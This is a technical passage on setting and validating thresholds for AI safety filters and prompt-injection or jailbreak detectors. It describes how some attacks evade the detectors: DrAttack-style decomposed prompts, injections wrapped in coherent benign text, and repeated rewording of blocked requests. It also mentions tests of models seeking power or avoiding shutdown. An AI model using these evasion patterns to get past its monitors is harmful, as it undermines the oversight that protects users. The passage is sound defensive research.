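The algorithm picks the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. It makes no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but the examples must be independent draws from the same population as future benign requests.

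The safest threshold is just above the highest score, where v(n) = (1 − α)^n. If v(n) exceeds δ, no lower threshold can meet the guarantee, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. A cap of 5% with 95% confidence therefore needs at least 59 examples. The size of the training set doesn't affect this minimum, though a better-trained classifier will miss fewer harmful requests at the resulting threshold.

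Many published thresholds were set with fewer examples than their nominal cap requires. The robot-instruction study mentioned earlier calibrated guards on 71 benign instructions, which can support a cap no lower than 4.1%. In one setting, *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a comparison of jailbreak detectors, uses 200 prompts to set thresholds for a 1% false positive rate. The lowest threshold that flags only two of 200 has a true rate between 0.3% and 3.6% in 95% of samples. The study sensibly measures the actual rate on separate prompts instead of assuming it is 1%.

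An operator can also use the algorithm to cap misses, by sorting the scores of harmful examples from the other end. Tong and colleagues did this with forecasts of state-led mass killings, for which they had 6,365 observations but only 60 killings. They set aside half of the killings to choose the threshold, so the lowest cap they could guarantee at 90% confidence was 7.4%. For their best classifier, they suggested capping missed killings at 20%, with false alarms in up to 40% of the other cases.

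### Normal tolerance limits

An operator who is willing to assume that scores are normal needs far fewer examples. A one-sided tolerance limit is a threshold set at

mean − K × standard deviation

of the harmful scores in the sample. The multiplier K is large enough that, with 95% confidence, at least 99% of all harmful requests score above the threshold. With unlimited data K would be 2.33, the usual normal value. With 30 examples it is 3.06, to allow for errors in the estimated mean and standard deviation. The table in the *Reliability & Life Testing Handbook, Volume 1* gives 5.74 for five examples and 10.55 for three.

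In the running example, suppose 30 harmful examples have exactly the true mean of 4 and standard deviation of 1. The tolerance limit puts the threshold at 0.94, where the filter flags about 17% of benign requests. With unlimited data, the threshold would be 1.67 and the filter would flag 4.7% of them.

The umbrella algorithm can't give this guarantee with fewer than 299 examples. The tolerance limit can, but like the fitted normal curves described earlier, it depends on the assumed shape of the tail. With 30 examples the operator can hardly check that assumption, because about three quarters of such samples contain none of the lowest-scoring 1% of harmful requests.

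### A bound for every threshold at once

Some operators want to look at the whole range of thresholds before choosing one. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality allows this. It limits the largest gap, at any score, between the share of examples below that score and the true share. With probability 1 − δ, the gap is at most

ε = √[ln(2/δ) / (2n)].

With 10,000 benign examples and 95% confidence, ε is about 1.4 percentage points. If the measured false positive rate is 0.05%, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1.4%, so the bound is too loose to check a target of 0.05%. Reducing ε to 0.05 percentage points would take about 7.4 million examples. By contrast, if a threshold fixed in advance flags five of 10,000 benign examples, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound is 0.105%.

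The DKW bound is this loose because it uses the same margin of error at every threshold. With 10,000 examples, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points for a measured rate near 50% but only 0.02 points for one near 0.05%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes bounds that also cover every threshold but are tighter in the tail. For a threshold at the highest of 1,000 benign scores, the DKW inequality gives an upper bound of about 4% on the true false positive rate at 90% confidence, and one of the paper's bounds gives 0.46%. That is twice the 0.23% bound for that threshold alone, because the paper's bound also covers every other threshold.

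### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn any score into a statement about error rates by ranking it among calibration scores. For a new request with score s, the conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of benign calibration scores at or above s) / (n + 1).

If a benign request is exchangeable with the calibration set, the chance that p ≤ α is at most α. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new request is equally likely, which is true if all of them are random draws from the same population. Flagging requests with p ≤ 1% therefore gives an expected false positive rate of at most 1%.

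In the running example, a request with a p-value of 0.5% scores about 2.58, and at the example's base rate it is still 99.9% likely to be benign. The p-value is therefore not the probability that the request is benign.

The guarantee is also an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, although the operator will use only one. According to Bates and colleagues, the achieved rate for a single set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and n + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (n + 1)α rounded down. With 1,000 benign examples and a 1% target, ℓ is 10, and the achieved rate is between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. The same threshold applies to every later request, so the error from an unlucky set doesn't average out over time.

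The difference between an average guarantee and a high-confidence one is easiest to see with the same 1,000 benign examples and 1% target:

| Rule | Calibration examples flagged | Average true false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% | Harmful requests missed at the average rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag at most 1% of the examples | 10 | 1.10% | 58% | 4.4% |
| Conformal p-value of at most 1% | 9 | 1.00% | 46% | 4.7% |
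| Umbrella algorithm, 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 2.9% | 7.7% |

The conformal correction hardly changes the threshold. An operator who has promised customers a rate below 1% should use the umbrella algorithm and accept more misses. An operator who recalibrates many filters and cares about their average rate can use conformal p-values.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration examples for most purposes. With that many examples and a target error rate of 10%, the achieved rate is typically between 8% and 12%. For a target of 0.05%, a conformal filter with 1,000 examples could never flag anything, because its smallest possible p-value is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, which is above the target. It needs at least 1,999 examples to flag anything, and about 20,000 to get the same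 relative precision as in the table.

Conformal p-values need no harmful examples, so they suit detectors trained only on safe data. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) describes one such detector, which flags unusual activity inside a language model. On Llama 3 8B, its area under the ROC curve was 0.937, compared with 0.972 for a simple classifier trained on both safe and unsafe inputs. A conformal threshold could cap the false positives of either detector, but it would not guarantee any limit on missed harmful inputs.

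### Conformal risk control

A cap on the miss rate treats all misses alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal guarantee to any loss that has a maximum value B and never rises as the filter becomes stricter. For a harm filter, the rule is to choose the highest threshold at which

(total loss on the calibration set + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α. Suppose an operator assigns a loss of 1 to a missed weapons request and 0.1 to a less serious miss, and wants an average loss of at most 0.01 per harmful request. With 299 harmful examples, the total loss can be at most 2, so the filter could miss two weapons requests, or one weapons request and ten less serious ones.

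If every miss counts as 1, the rule allows two misses in 299, whereas the umbrella algorithm allows none. This makes the rule's guarantee weaker, with a 42% chance that the true miss rate exceeds 1%. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and favours the high-confidence kind when a single violation is serious and the operator has enough calibration data. Many harm filters meet the first condition but lack the data.

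The requirement that the loss never rises as the filter gets stricter excludes some useful measures. Precision, for example, can fall when a higher threshold drops a true positive. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that without this requirement, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee still holds approximately if the calibration set is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) ties the guarantee to stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one example hardly changes the result.

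*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies the method to multi-turn jailbreaks. It calibrates the threshold on malicious conversations, each labelled with the turn at which the model first gives an unsafe response. The threshold then ensures that, on average over calibration sets, the system stops at least a chosen share of attacks before the user sees an unsafe response.

The guarantee reportedly held in tests with as few as 15 malicious conversations, but it is loose at that size. If the target is to stop 90% of attacks, the threshold has to catch all 15, and the true miss rate would still exceed 18% for one calibration set in 20. A 99% target would need at least 99 malicious conversations, because with fewer the rule stops every conversation immediately, malicious or not.

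A guarantee on misses also doesn't limit how many benign conversations the filter stops. When the researchers let Conf-Guard stop 5% of benign conversations, its best version missed 3% to 13% of attacks written by a language model. On two datasets built from human red-teamers' prompts, it missed 20% and 47%. Guaranteeing a low miss rate on those two datasets would have meant stopping far more than 5% of benign conversations.

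### Learn then Test

*Learn then Test*, a 2021 paper by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, tests, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its error rate is above the cap α. The operator accepts the threshold only if the calibration data make that hypothesis implausible. For a miss rate, the p-value is the chance that a filter with a true miss rate of exactly α would miss no more calibration examples than the tested filter did.

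Testing more thresholds raises the chance of accepting a bad one. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of thresholds tested. With 20 candidates and δ = 5%, each threshold has to pass at 0.25%. Even with no misses, this raises the number of examples needed for a 1% cap from 299 to 597.

Fixed-sequence testing avoids this penalty when the operator knows in advance which thresholds are safest. The operator tests the safest one at the full 5% level, moves to the next safest only if it passes, and stops at the first failure. For a single error rate that moves in only one direction as the threshold rises, this procedure chooses essentially the same threshold as the umbrella algorithm.

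The method guarantees that, with probability 1 − δ, every accepted threshold meets the cap. The operator can therefore choose the accepted threshold that performs best on another measure, even one calculated from the same examples. The method also works for precision and for several caps at once, provided the operator can calculate valid p-values. *MultiRisk* (2025) instead controls several risks by setting thresholds one after another.

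### ConformalGuard

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested how much conformal calibration helps in practice. The task in their October study was to separate legitimate messages from phishing and spam in a set of 39,935 public emails. The scores came from a version of BERT trained for the task and from two older general-purpose models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which the researchers prompted for a probability of phishing.

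The researchers aimed for a false positive rate of 1%. The conformal method ranked each test email against 2,000 legitimate ones. They compared this with choosing a threshold on a separate validation set, using either raw scores or scores calibrated by temperature scaling or isotonic regression. Of the 7,991 test emails, 3,911 were legitimate.

| Classifier | Distinct scores | False positives, raw threshold | False positives, conformal | Recall, raw threshold | Recall, conformal |
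|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

Temperature scaling gave the same results as the raw threshold for all three models. Isotonic regression also did for Claude and GPT-4o, but it raised false positives to 1.3% for BERT. Only the conformal method kept false positives below 1% for every model.

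The Claude comparison probably overstates the value of the conformal correction. A threshold that flagged at most 1% of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails would almost never flag 4% of similar test emails by chance. The higher rate more likely came from how the validation method handled tied scores, or from a difference between the two sets of emails. Bista and colleagues acknowledge that a raw threshold chosen with knowledge of the test labels could match the conformal one exactly.

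Coarse scores also explain GPT-4o's loss of recall. With only ten possible scores, the next threshold down would have exceeded the 1% target, so the method stopped at 0.1%. Bista and colleagues judged the result unfit for use. They then ran GPT-4o with some randomness in its answers. A single run with the conformal threshold caught 28.5% of unwanted emails. Averaging three runs produced 105 distinct scores and caught 73.2%, with a false positive rate of 0.5%. Breaking ties at random instead raised recall to 80%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on the random draw.

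The researchers also estimated the effect on workload if 2% of emails were unwanted. With BERT, the conformal threshold cut false alarms by 25 per 10,000 emails (95% interval 10 to 43), from 83 to 58. But BERT's raw threshold had already met the 1% target, so the reduction came from a slightly stricter threshold that the operator could have chosen without a conformal method.

BERT's false positive rate had the same average with smaller calibration sets but varied more from sample to sample. Over repeated samples of 100 legitimate emails, the rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation fell to 0.2 points. Bista and colleagues recommend using at least 1,000 legitimate examples and recalibrating after any change to the model or prompt. They also found that the guarantee can fail when the source of legitimate emails changes.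 BERT calibrated on Enron's emails flagged 2.1% of legitimate emails from another collection.

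## Heavy tails, mixtures and other non-normal scores

A normal tolerance limit can set a threshold from 30 harmful examples because it takes the shape of the tail for granted. If the real shape is different, the resulting error grows with distance from the average. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal, shows how large the error can be. This table gives the share of scores above each distance from the mean, with the t distribution rescaled to the same standard deviation:

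| Standard deviations above the mean | Normal | Student t |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.69% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.31% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.16% |

The normal and t distributions have almost the same share of scores beyond 2 standard deviations, but beyond 4 the t distribution has about a hundred times the normal distribution's share. Far from the mean, the t distribution's tail shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/x³, so doubling the distance divides the share beyond it by about eight. The normal tail shrinks much faster, roughly like e^(−x²/2).

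If the benign scores in the running example had this t shape, the threshold of 3.09, set to flag 0.1% of benign requests, would flag 0.64%. To get back to 0.1%, the operator would have to raise the threshold to 5.90 and miss 97% of harmful requests.

With a few hundred examples, an operator could tell these two distributions apart, because far fewer t scores lie more than 1 standard deviation from the mean. A small group of unusual scores is harder to notice. If 0.3% of benign requests had scores around 4 and the rest followed N(0,1), the share above 1 would rise only from 15.9% to 16.1%, while the share above 4 would be about fifty times larger. Small samples of harmful requests can also miss a heavy tail. If harmful scores followed the t distribution, 73% of samples of 100 would contain no scores 4 or more standard deviations below the mean.

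### A disguised minority

Harmful requests are also a mixture, since some people ask openly and others disguise what they want. Suppose that 95% of harmful requests in the running example follow N(4,1) as before, and that the other 5% are disguised and follow N(1,1). At a threshold of 2, the miss rate is

0.95 × Φ(−2) + 0.05 × Φ(1) = 6.4%,

instead of 2.3%. The disguised requests are one in twenty of the harmful ones but account for two thirds of the misses.

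A histogram would not reveal the two groups, because the combined distribution has a single peak and a slightly longer left tail. A normal curve fitted to it would have a mean of 3.85 and a standard deviation of 1.19. It would predict a miss rate of 6.1% at a threshold of 2, which is nearly right. But an operator who used it to find the threshold for a 1% miss rate would choose 1.07, where the true rate is 2.8%.

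To miss only 1%, the operator would need a threshold near 0.15, which blocks about 44% of benign requests. Moving there from 1.67, the right threshold if nobody disguised anything, would cost more than 100,000 false blocks for each additional harmful request caught. Improving the classifier's scores for disguised requests would help far more:

| Average score of the disguised 5% | Threshold for a 1% miss rate | Benign requests blocked |
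|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 2 | 1.05 | 15% |
| 3 | 1.53 | 6.3% |
| 4 (no disguise) | 1.67 | 4.7% |

Adding the disguised requests lowers the area under the ROC curve only from 0.998 to 0.986, even though the false positive rate needed for a 1% miss rate rises ninefold. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) found that the detectors with the best overall ranking were not always the best under strict limits on false positives.

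*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a real mixture of this kind. Its small prompt classifier gave average scores of 0.79 and 0.63 to two families of attack. The default threshold caught every prompt encoded in Base64 and every prompt with a machine-generated suffix meant to defeat safety training. Catching DrAttack prompts, which break up a harmful request and hide the pieces in a harmless-looking template, required a threshold of 0.03. The paper suggests adapting the threshold to the type of attack, but an operator rarely knows the type in advance. The system looks for phrases such as "For educational purposes", which honest users also write.

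Unusual benign requests limit what a threshold can do in the same way. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the text a model reads. The test included 1,472 harmless prompts chosen to resemble attacks. Even with a threshold chosen in hindsight from those prompts' labels, one detector could not catch half of the attacks without flagging at least 15.5% of the harmless prompts, so a better method of choosing the threshold would not have solved the problem.

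Variation in document length can also produce a mixture of score distributions. The detector in *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) splits a document into overlapping windows and keeps the highest window score. A longer document has more chances of a high score, so the false positive rate at a fixed threshold of 0.5 rises with length. The detector still ranks documents well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9978 even at 2,000 words, so an operator could fix most of the problem by setting a separate threshold for each range of lengths.

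### Scores that pile up near 0 and 1

Scores from Ahmed and colleagues' classifier cluster together, like those from the reasoning guards described earlier. The benign scores had a median of 0.0003 and a mean of 0.0021, seven times the median, because a few prompts scored far higher than the rest. A normal curve can't describe scores this skewed, and it would also give some requests probability scores below zero.

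Missed attacks can get scores similar to those of benign requests. Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested three public prompt injection detectors, setting each threshold to flag 1% of the benign prompts in one dataset. The thresholds were 0.004, 0.021 and 0.028. At these thresholds, the miss rate ranged from 1% to 97% across different kinds of attack, and the detectors gave the missed attacks an average probability of at least 99% of being safe.

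This confidence follows largely from the thresholds, although Biswas presents it as the central finding. If the threshold is 0.028, every missed attack must score below 0.028, so the detector's confidence that it is safe has to exceed 97%. It matters more whether attacks still tend to score higher than benign documents when the scores are low. A language model that Biswas used as a fourth detector missed 80.5% of injections that change a model's task without any harmful wording, but its area under the ROC curve for them was 0.909, so it still mostly ranked them above benign documents. Since it flagged only 0.1% of the benign documents, a lower threshold would probably have caught many more attacks with a tolerable number of false positives.

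Log-odds spread out probabilities crowded near zero. For example, 0.0001 and 0.01 are 4.6 apart on that scale. An operator who stores probabilities rounded to two decimal places loses the information needed to choose a threshold in that range.

Coarse ratings discard detail needed to set a precise threshold. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used a judge that rates harmfulness as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted ratings of 0.75 or more as harmful. In the running example, suppose the classifier rounded its scores to whole numbers. Flagging ratings of 3 or more would block 0.62% of benign requests, and flagging 4 or more would block 0.02%. An operator with a cap of 0.1% would have to flag only ratings of 4 or more and would miss 31% of harmful requests, compared with 18% for unrounded scores.

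### When a higher score means lower odds of harm

A threshold makes sense only if the odds of harm rise with the score. In the running example they always do, but heavy tails can change that. If benign scores follow the rescaled t distribution and harmful ones follow N(4,1), the harmful density is about 260 times the benign one at a score of 4.8. At 8 the two are roughly equal. At 9 the harmful density is about a sixtieth of the benign one, and a request with that score would be less likely to be harmful than one that scores 1.

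By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best filter would then block a band of scores and allow the very highest. Allowing requests that score above 8 would avoid blocking about 400 benign requests in a million. But it would also let attackers through if they learned to push their scores above the band, and it assumes that the scores of harmful requests have a normal tail, which no realistic sample could confirm. It is safer to send the few requests that score above 8 to a reviewer.

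ProtectAI-v2, one of the detectors Biswas tested, was worse at ranking documents with injections above those without. When the injections were short instructions placed at the end of ordinary emails and tables, it flagged 31% of the documents with a task-changing injection and 40% of those with no injection, so a flag was slight evidence that a document was safe. The area under the ROC curve was 0.424, whereas random ranking gives 0.5. For injected scams and misinformation it was 0.444, but with only 60 such attacks the difference from 0.5 could be due to chance.

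A further experiment by Biswas suggests why. The same instructions scored 0.600 on average when surrounded by 600 characters of neutral padding, but 0.007 when surrounded by 600 characters of a coherent, harmless document. The detector seems to treat ordinary surrounding text as evidence of safety, even though attackers need that kind of text to hide an injection.

An operator can detect this problem during the grouping step of isotonic regression by checking each group's harmful share before merging any groups. If the share falls as scores rise over a wide range, no single threshold will work well for that type of text, and the classifier needs retraining or replacing.

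### Setting the threshold from benign quantiles

Thresholds set by rank, like those of the umbrella algorithm, work for score distributions of any shape. Suppose an operator who wants to flag 0.1% of benign requests collects 10,000 benign scores and puts the threshold just above the eleventh highest. With normal scores, the threshold would be close to 3.09, with a standard error of 0.09. With the t distribution, it would be close to 5.90, with a standard error of about 0.6. The false positive rate would be equally close to 0.1% in both cases.

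In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a quantile of benign scores to set the threshold for AEGIS, a defence against prompt injection. AEGIS measures how far a language model's internal activations point in a direction associated with instructions rather than facts. Benign documents have heavy-tailed scores on this measure, so the researchers considered a fixed margin risky.

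Chen and colleagues set the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On test data, AEGIS with Qwen3-4B flagged 2.9% of benign inputs and missed at most 0.2% of each of eight types of attack. (The paper's text gives the false positive rate as 0.29%, but the accuracy it reports fits 2.9%.) With two Llama models, the false positive rate ranged from 1.2% to 7.8%, depending on the model and on which layers AEGIS read. Chen and colleagues write that the quantile ensures the detector triggers on at most the chosen share of benign queries. This holds for the calibration examples but not necessarily for other queries, as the 7.8% rate shows.

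By default, AEGIS standardizes each layer's score using the benign mean and standard deviation, then adds up the results. This does not reintroduce the assumption of normality, because the final threshold is again set from benign examples, but one heavy-tailed layer can still dominate the total.

*SearchInject* (2026) uses a similar rule to remove manipulated pages from search results. Its threshold of 0.973853 flagged 0.498% of clean calibration results, just under the 0.5% limit, and caught 80.4% of manipulated ones. The paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee a rate of at most 0.5% on new samples. The calibration results are also not all independent, because one page can appear for several queries.

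A quantile must be remeasured whenever the scale of the scores changes. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) gives this as a reason to avoid a fixed threshold. Its defence, AdvGuard, groups similar queries and scores large, dense groups higher, because they suggest that someone is rewording a question to extract a model's hidden instructions. It then applies Grubbs' test, which checks whether the highest score is too many standard deviations above the current batch's average.

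Grubbs' test adapts to the scale of the scores but assumes they are normal. For 100 scores, its usual one-sided cut-off is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. If the operator knew the true mean and standard deviation, about 7% of batches of 100 normal scores would contain at least one score above that cut-off, compared with 44% of batches from the rescaled t distribution. AdvGuard's benign scores may not have heavy tails, since they should stay within a narrow range according to the paper, but an operator should check this before relying on the test.

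### Bounds that hold for any shape

A quantile says nothing about scores higher than any in the sample. Mathematical inequalities can limit the share of such scores without assuming a particular distribution. For a score Z with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, Cantelli's inequality is

P(Z ≥ v) ≤ 1/(1 + v²).

At most 10% of any distribution can lie 3 or more standard deviations above its mean. *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals* (Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel, 2022) gives a short proof, in which Z is the number of standard deviations a score lies above the mean and v is a positive threshold. The quantity [(1 + vZ)/(1 + v²)]² is at least 1 whenever Z is at least v, and it is never negative. Its average, 1/(1 + v²), is therefore at least the probability that Z is v or more. This bound can't be improved without further assumptions, because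 for each v some distribution reaches it exactly. For v = 3, that distribution has 10% of scores at Z = 3 and the other 90% at Z = −1/3.

Few classifiers produce scores like that, and mild assumptions tighten the bound. If the distribution has a single peak, the limit falls to 4/9 of Cantelli's for any v above about 1.3. Mercadier and Strobel (2021), in *A one-sided Vysochanskii-Petunin inequality with financial applications*, derive this version. Ion and colleagues also list bounds for symmetric distributions:

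| Assumption | Share beyond 3 standard deviations | Distance needed for a share of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None | at most 10% | 9.9 |
| Symmetric | at most 5.6% | 7.1 |
| Single peak | at most 4.4% | 6.6 |
| Symmetric with a single peak | at most 2.5% | 4.7 |
| Student t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0.69% | 2.6 |
| Normal | 0.14% | 2.3 |

These bounds are usually too loose to set a threshold. In the running example, an operator who knows only the mean, the standard deviation and that the distribution has a single peak would need a threshold of −2.59 to guarantee a miss rate of at most 1%. That threshold blocks 99.5% of benign requests. Mercadier and Strobel found the single-peak bound similarly cautious for share prices. They compared it with the observed 1% quantile of losses for 1,748 firms over rolling 60-day periods. In more than 10 million comparisons, the observed losses never exceeded the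 bound.

The inequalities are more useful as a check on an existing threshold. At a threshold of 2, an operator who trusts only the means, the standard deviations and that each distribution has a single peak knows that neither error rate exceeds 8.9%. For a score that is never negative, the mean alone limits the share of scores at or above a threshold. The benign scores that Ahmed and colleagues measured averaged 0.0021, so lowering the threshold to 0.03 to catch DrAttack prompts couldn't have flagged more than 0.0021/0.03, or 7%, of those benign prompts.

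All of these limits depend on the true mean and standard deviation. With heavy tails, a sample often contains too few extreme scores, so its standard deviation is too small. The single-peak version also does not hold for scores that cluster at both 0 and 1.

### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory takes a middle course. It assumes a shape for the tail but none for the rest of the distribution. The operator picks a high cut-off u, which is separate from the filter's threshold, and looks only at the scores above it. For a wide range of distributions, if u is high enough, these scores approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

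P(S > s) = q · [1 + ξ(s − u)/β]^(−1/ξ),

where q is the share of all scores above u, β sets the scale and ξ is the shape parameter. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks like a power of the score. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes q·e^(−(s−u)/β), an exponential decline. If ξ is negative, the scores have an upper limit. As with kernel smoothing, an operator should normally convert probabilities to log-odds first. To estimate misses instead of false positives, the operator reverses the sign of the harmful scores and studies their lower tail in the same way.

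For the rescaled t distribution, ξ is 1/3. With a cut-off of 2, q is 2.03%, and a β of 0.76 gives the correct average excess over the cut-off. The formula then gives 0.31% of scores above 4, which matches the true figure, and 0.022% above 10, compared with a true 0.021%. An exponential tail with the same average excess would give 0.35% above 4, which is close, but only 0.002% above 10, about one eleventh of the true figure.

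The shape parameter ξ is hard to estimate. With k scores above the cut-off, the usual maximum-likelihood estimate has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. A sample of 10,000 benign scores would have about 200 above 2, which gives a 95% interval for ξ of roughly 0.15 to 0.52. If the average excess stays the same, the estimated share above 10 then ranges from about 0.01% to 0.03%. That range may be narrow enough for false positives. A set of 100 harmful examples has perhaps ten scores in the relevant tail, too few to rule out either a heavy tail or a bounded one.

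The cut-off u needs to be high enough to exclude ordinary scores that the formula doesn't describe, but low enough to leave enough scores to fit. To help choose it, operators often plot the average excess over u for a range of cut-offs. The plot is a straight line where the generalised Pareto formula holds and ξ is below 1, so the operator looks for the lowest cut-off above which the plot is roughly straight and the estimate of ξ is roughly stable.

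Even a reasonable cut-off can mislead, because the tails of some distributions approach the formula slowly. The normal distribution's tail has a shape parameter of zero only in the limit. If an operator takes a cut-off of 2 and assumes the limit already applies, the exponential formula puts 0.011% of normally distributed scores above 4, more than three times the true share. This error is at least cautious about false positives, since it overestimates their rate.

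No choice of cut-off can correct for a group missing from the sample. If the calibration set contains no disguised requests, its tail shows only how low undisguised ones can score.

### Forecasting rare model behaviour

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested tail extrapolation on language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tried to use a few hundred queries to predict the highest risk of a harmful response to any single query among tens of thousands. For each query, they measured the probability p that the model would produce a harmful output and transformed it into the score ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out small probabilities.

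They assumed that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly, as aψ + b. This is the exponential case, with a shape parameter of zero. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extended it to a share of 1/n to predict the highest score among n queries. For comparison, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, a method they call log-normal.

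The main experiment covered 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 questions about biological agents, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computing time, p was usually the probability of one specific sentence, such as a statement of how to make chlorine gas. Jones and colleagues made forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 queries from as few as 100 and measured the errors in powers of ten:

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, log-normal |
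|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among n queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 means the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 50, and an error of 2.4 means a factor of about 250. The tail method came within a factor of ten of the highest probability 72% of the time. Underestimating that probability is more dangerous than overestimating it, and the tail method underestimated it in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

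The second row is the clearest evidence against trusting a fit to the middle of the distribution. As the test set grew from 100 to 1,000 queries, the tail method's error fell from 0.84 to 0.76, but the log-normal fit's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. Adding more ordinary queries did not correct the log-normal fit's assumption about rare ones.

The advantage was smaller in multiple-choice tests of whether a model would seek power or avoid being shut down, where the average errors in probability were 0.05 and 0.12. When the researchers averaged over random sets of questions, the two methods performed about equally well. They also warn that a line through ten points is sensitive to the test set, and that they did not study what happens when the kind of query changes between testing and use.

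The same calculation would work for a filter, with benign log-odds scores in place of ψ. Errors of this size would be acceptable for telling a one-in-a-thousand false alarm rate from a one-in-a-million rate, but far too large for showing that a filter meets a 0.05% cap.

Angell and colleagues criticise relying on a single hand-written sentence, since a model can give the same dangerous answer in many ways. They estimate the probability of any harmful response by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe, then weighting each response by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than testing the original model directly. The estimates were extremely uneven across queries. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million for one question about spreading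 xenophobic attitudes and 28% for a rewording of it.

Those estimates also gave accurate forecasts of the worst risk among unseen queries, although the test was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used. Angell and colleagues randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 questions, using 30% to forecast the worst risk in the other 70%. The forecast therefore covered only 2.3 times as many queries as it was based on, and rewordings of the same question appeared in both parts.

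## Repeated attempts and the dependence between them

The miss rate describes a single attempt, but a user can reword a blocked request and try again. The n-attempt miss rate is the probability that at least one of n attempts at the same harmful aim passes the filter. If each attempt passes with probability p, independently of the others, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so

n-attempt miss rate = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

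If each harmful attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of passing the filter, the chance that at least one passes is 1% after ten attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. Someone prepared to make 1,000 attempts would therefore probably get at least one past the filter.

If attempts are completely dependent, repeating them doesn't raise the miss rate. Suppose one harmful aim in 1,000 passes however the user words it, and the others never pass. The miss rate is 0.1% for a single attempt and still 0.1% after 1,000 attempts. A test with one attempt per aim gives the same miss rate here as in the independent case, so an operator can't use it to determine which case applies.

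### Aims that differ in difficulty

Most filters probably lie between these extremes, because some harmful aims are easier to get past them than others. The usual model gives each aim its own success probability and treats attempts at that aim as independent. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses it for AI agents that run the same task several times. A convenient choice is to let the probability vary across aims as a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), whose mean is α/(α + β). The number of successes in a fixed number of attempts then follows a Beta–Binomial distribution, and the n-attempt miss rate is

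1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + n − 1)/(α + β + n − 1)].

Each factor is the probability that the next attempt fails, given that all earlier ones failed. The factors rise towards 1 because a long run of failures is evidence that the aim is hard to achieve. With a Beta(0.1, 99.9) distribution, the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of passing, but after 1,000 failures the next attempt has only a 0.009% chance.

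Every column in this table has the same miss rate for a single attempt:

| Attempts | Independent | Beta(0.1, 99.9) | Beta(0.01, 9.99) | Completely dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.7% | 2.4% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 21% | 4.6% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 37% | 6.7% | 0.1% |

The correlation between the outcomes of two attempts at the same aim is 1/(α + β + 1). For Beta(0.1, 99.9) this is only about 0.01, yet it lowers the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds from 63% under independence to 21%. For Beta(0.01, 9.99) the correlation is 0.09. After one success, the next attempt at the same aim would succeed 9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a first attempt.

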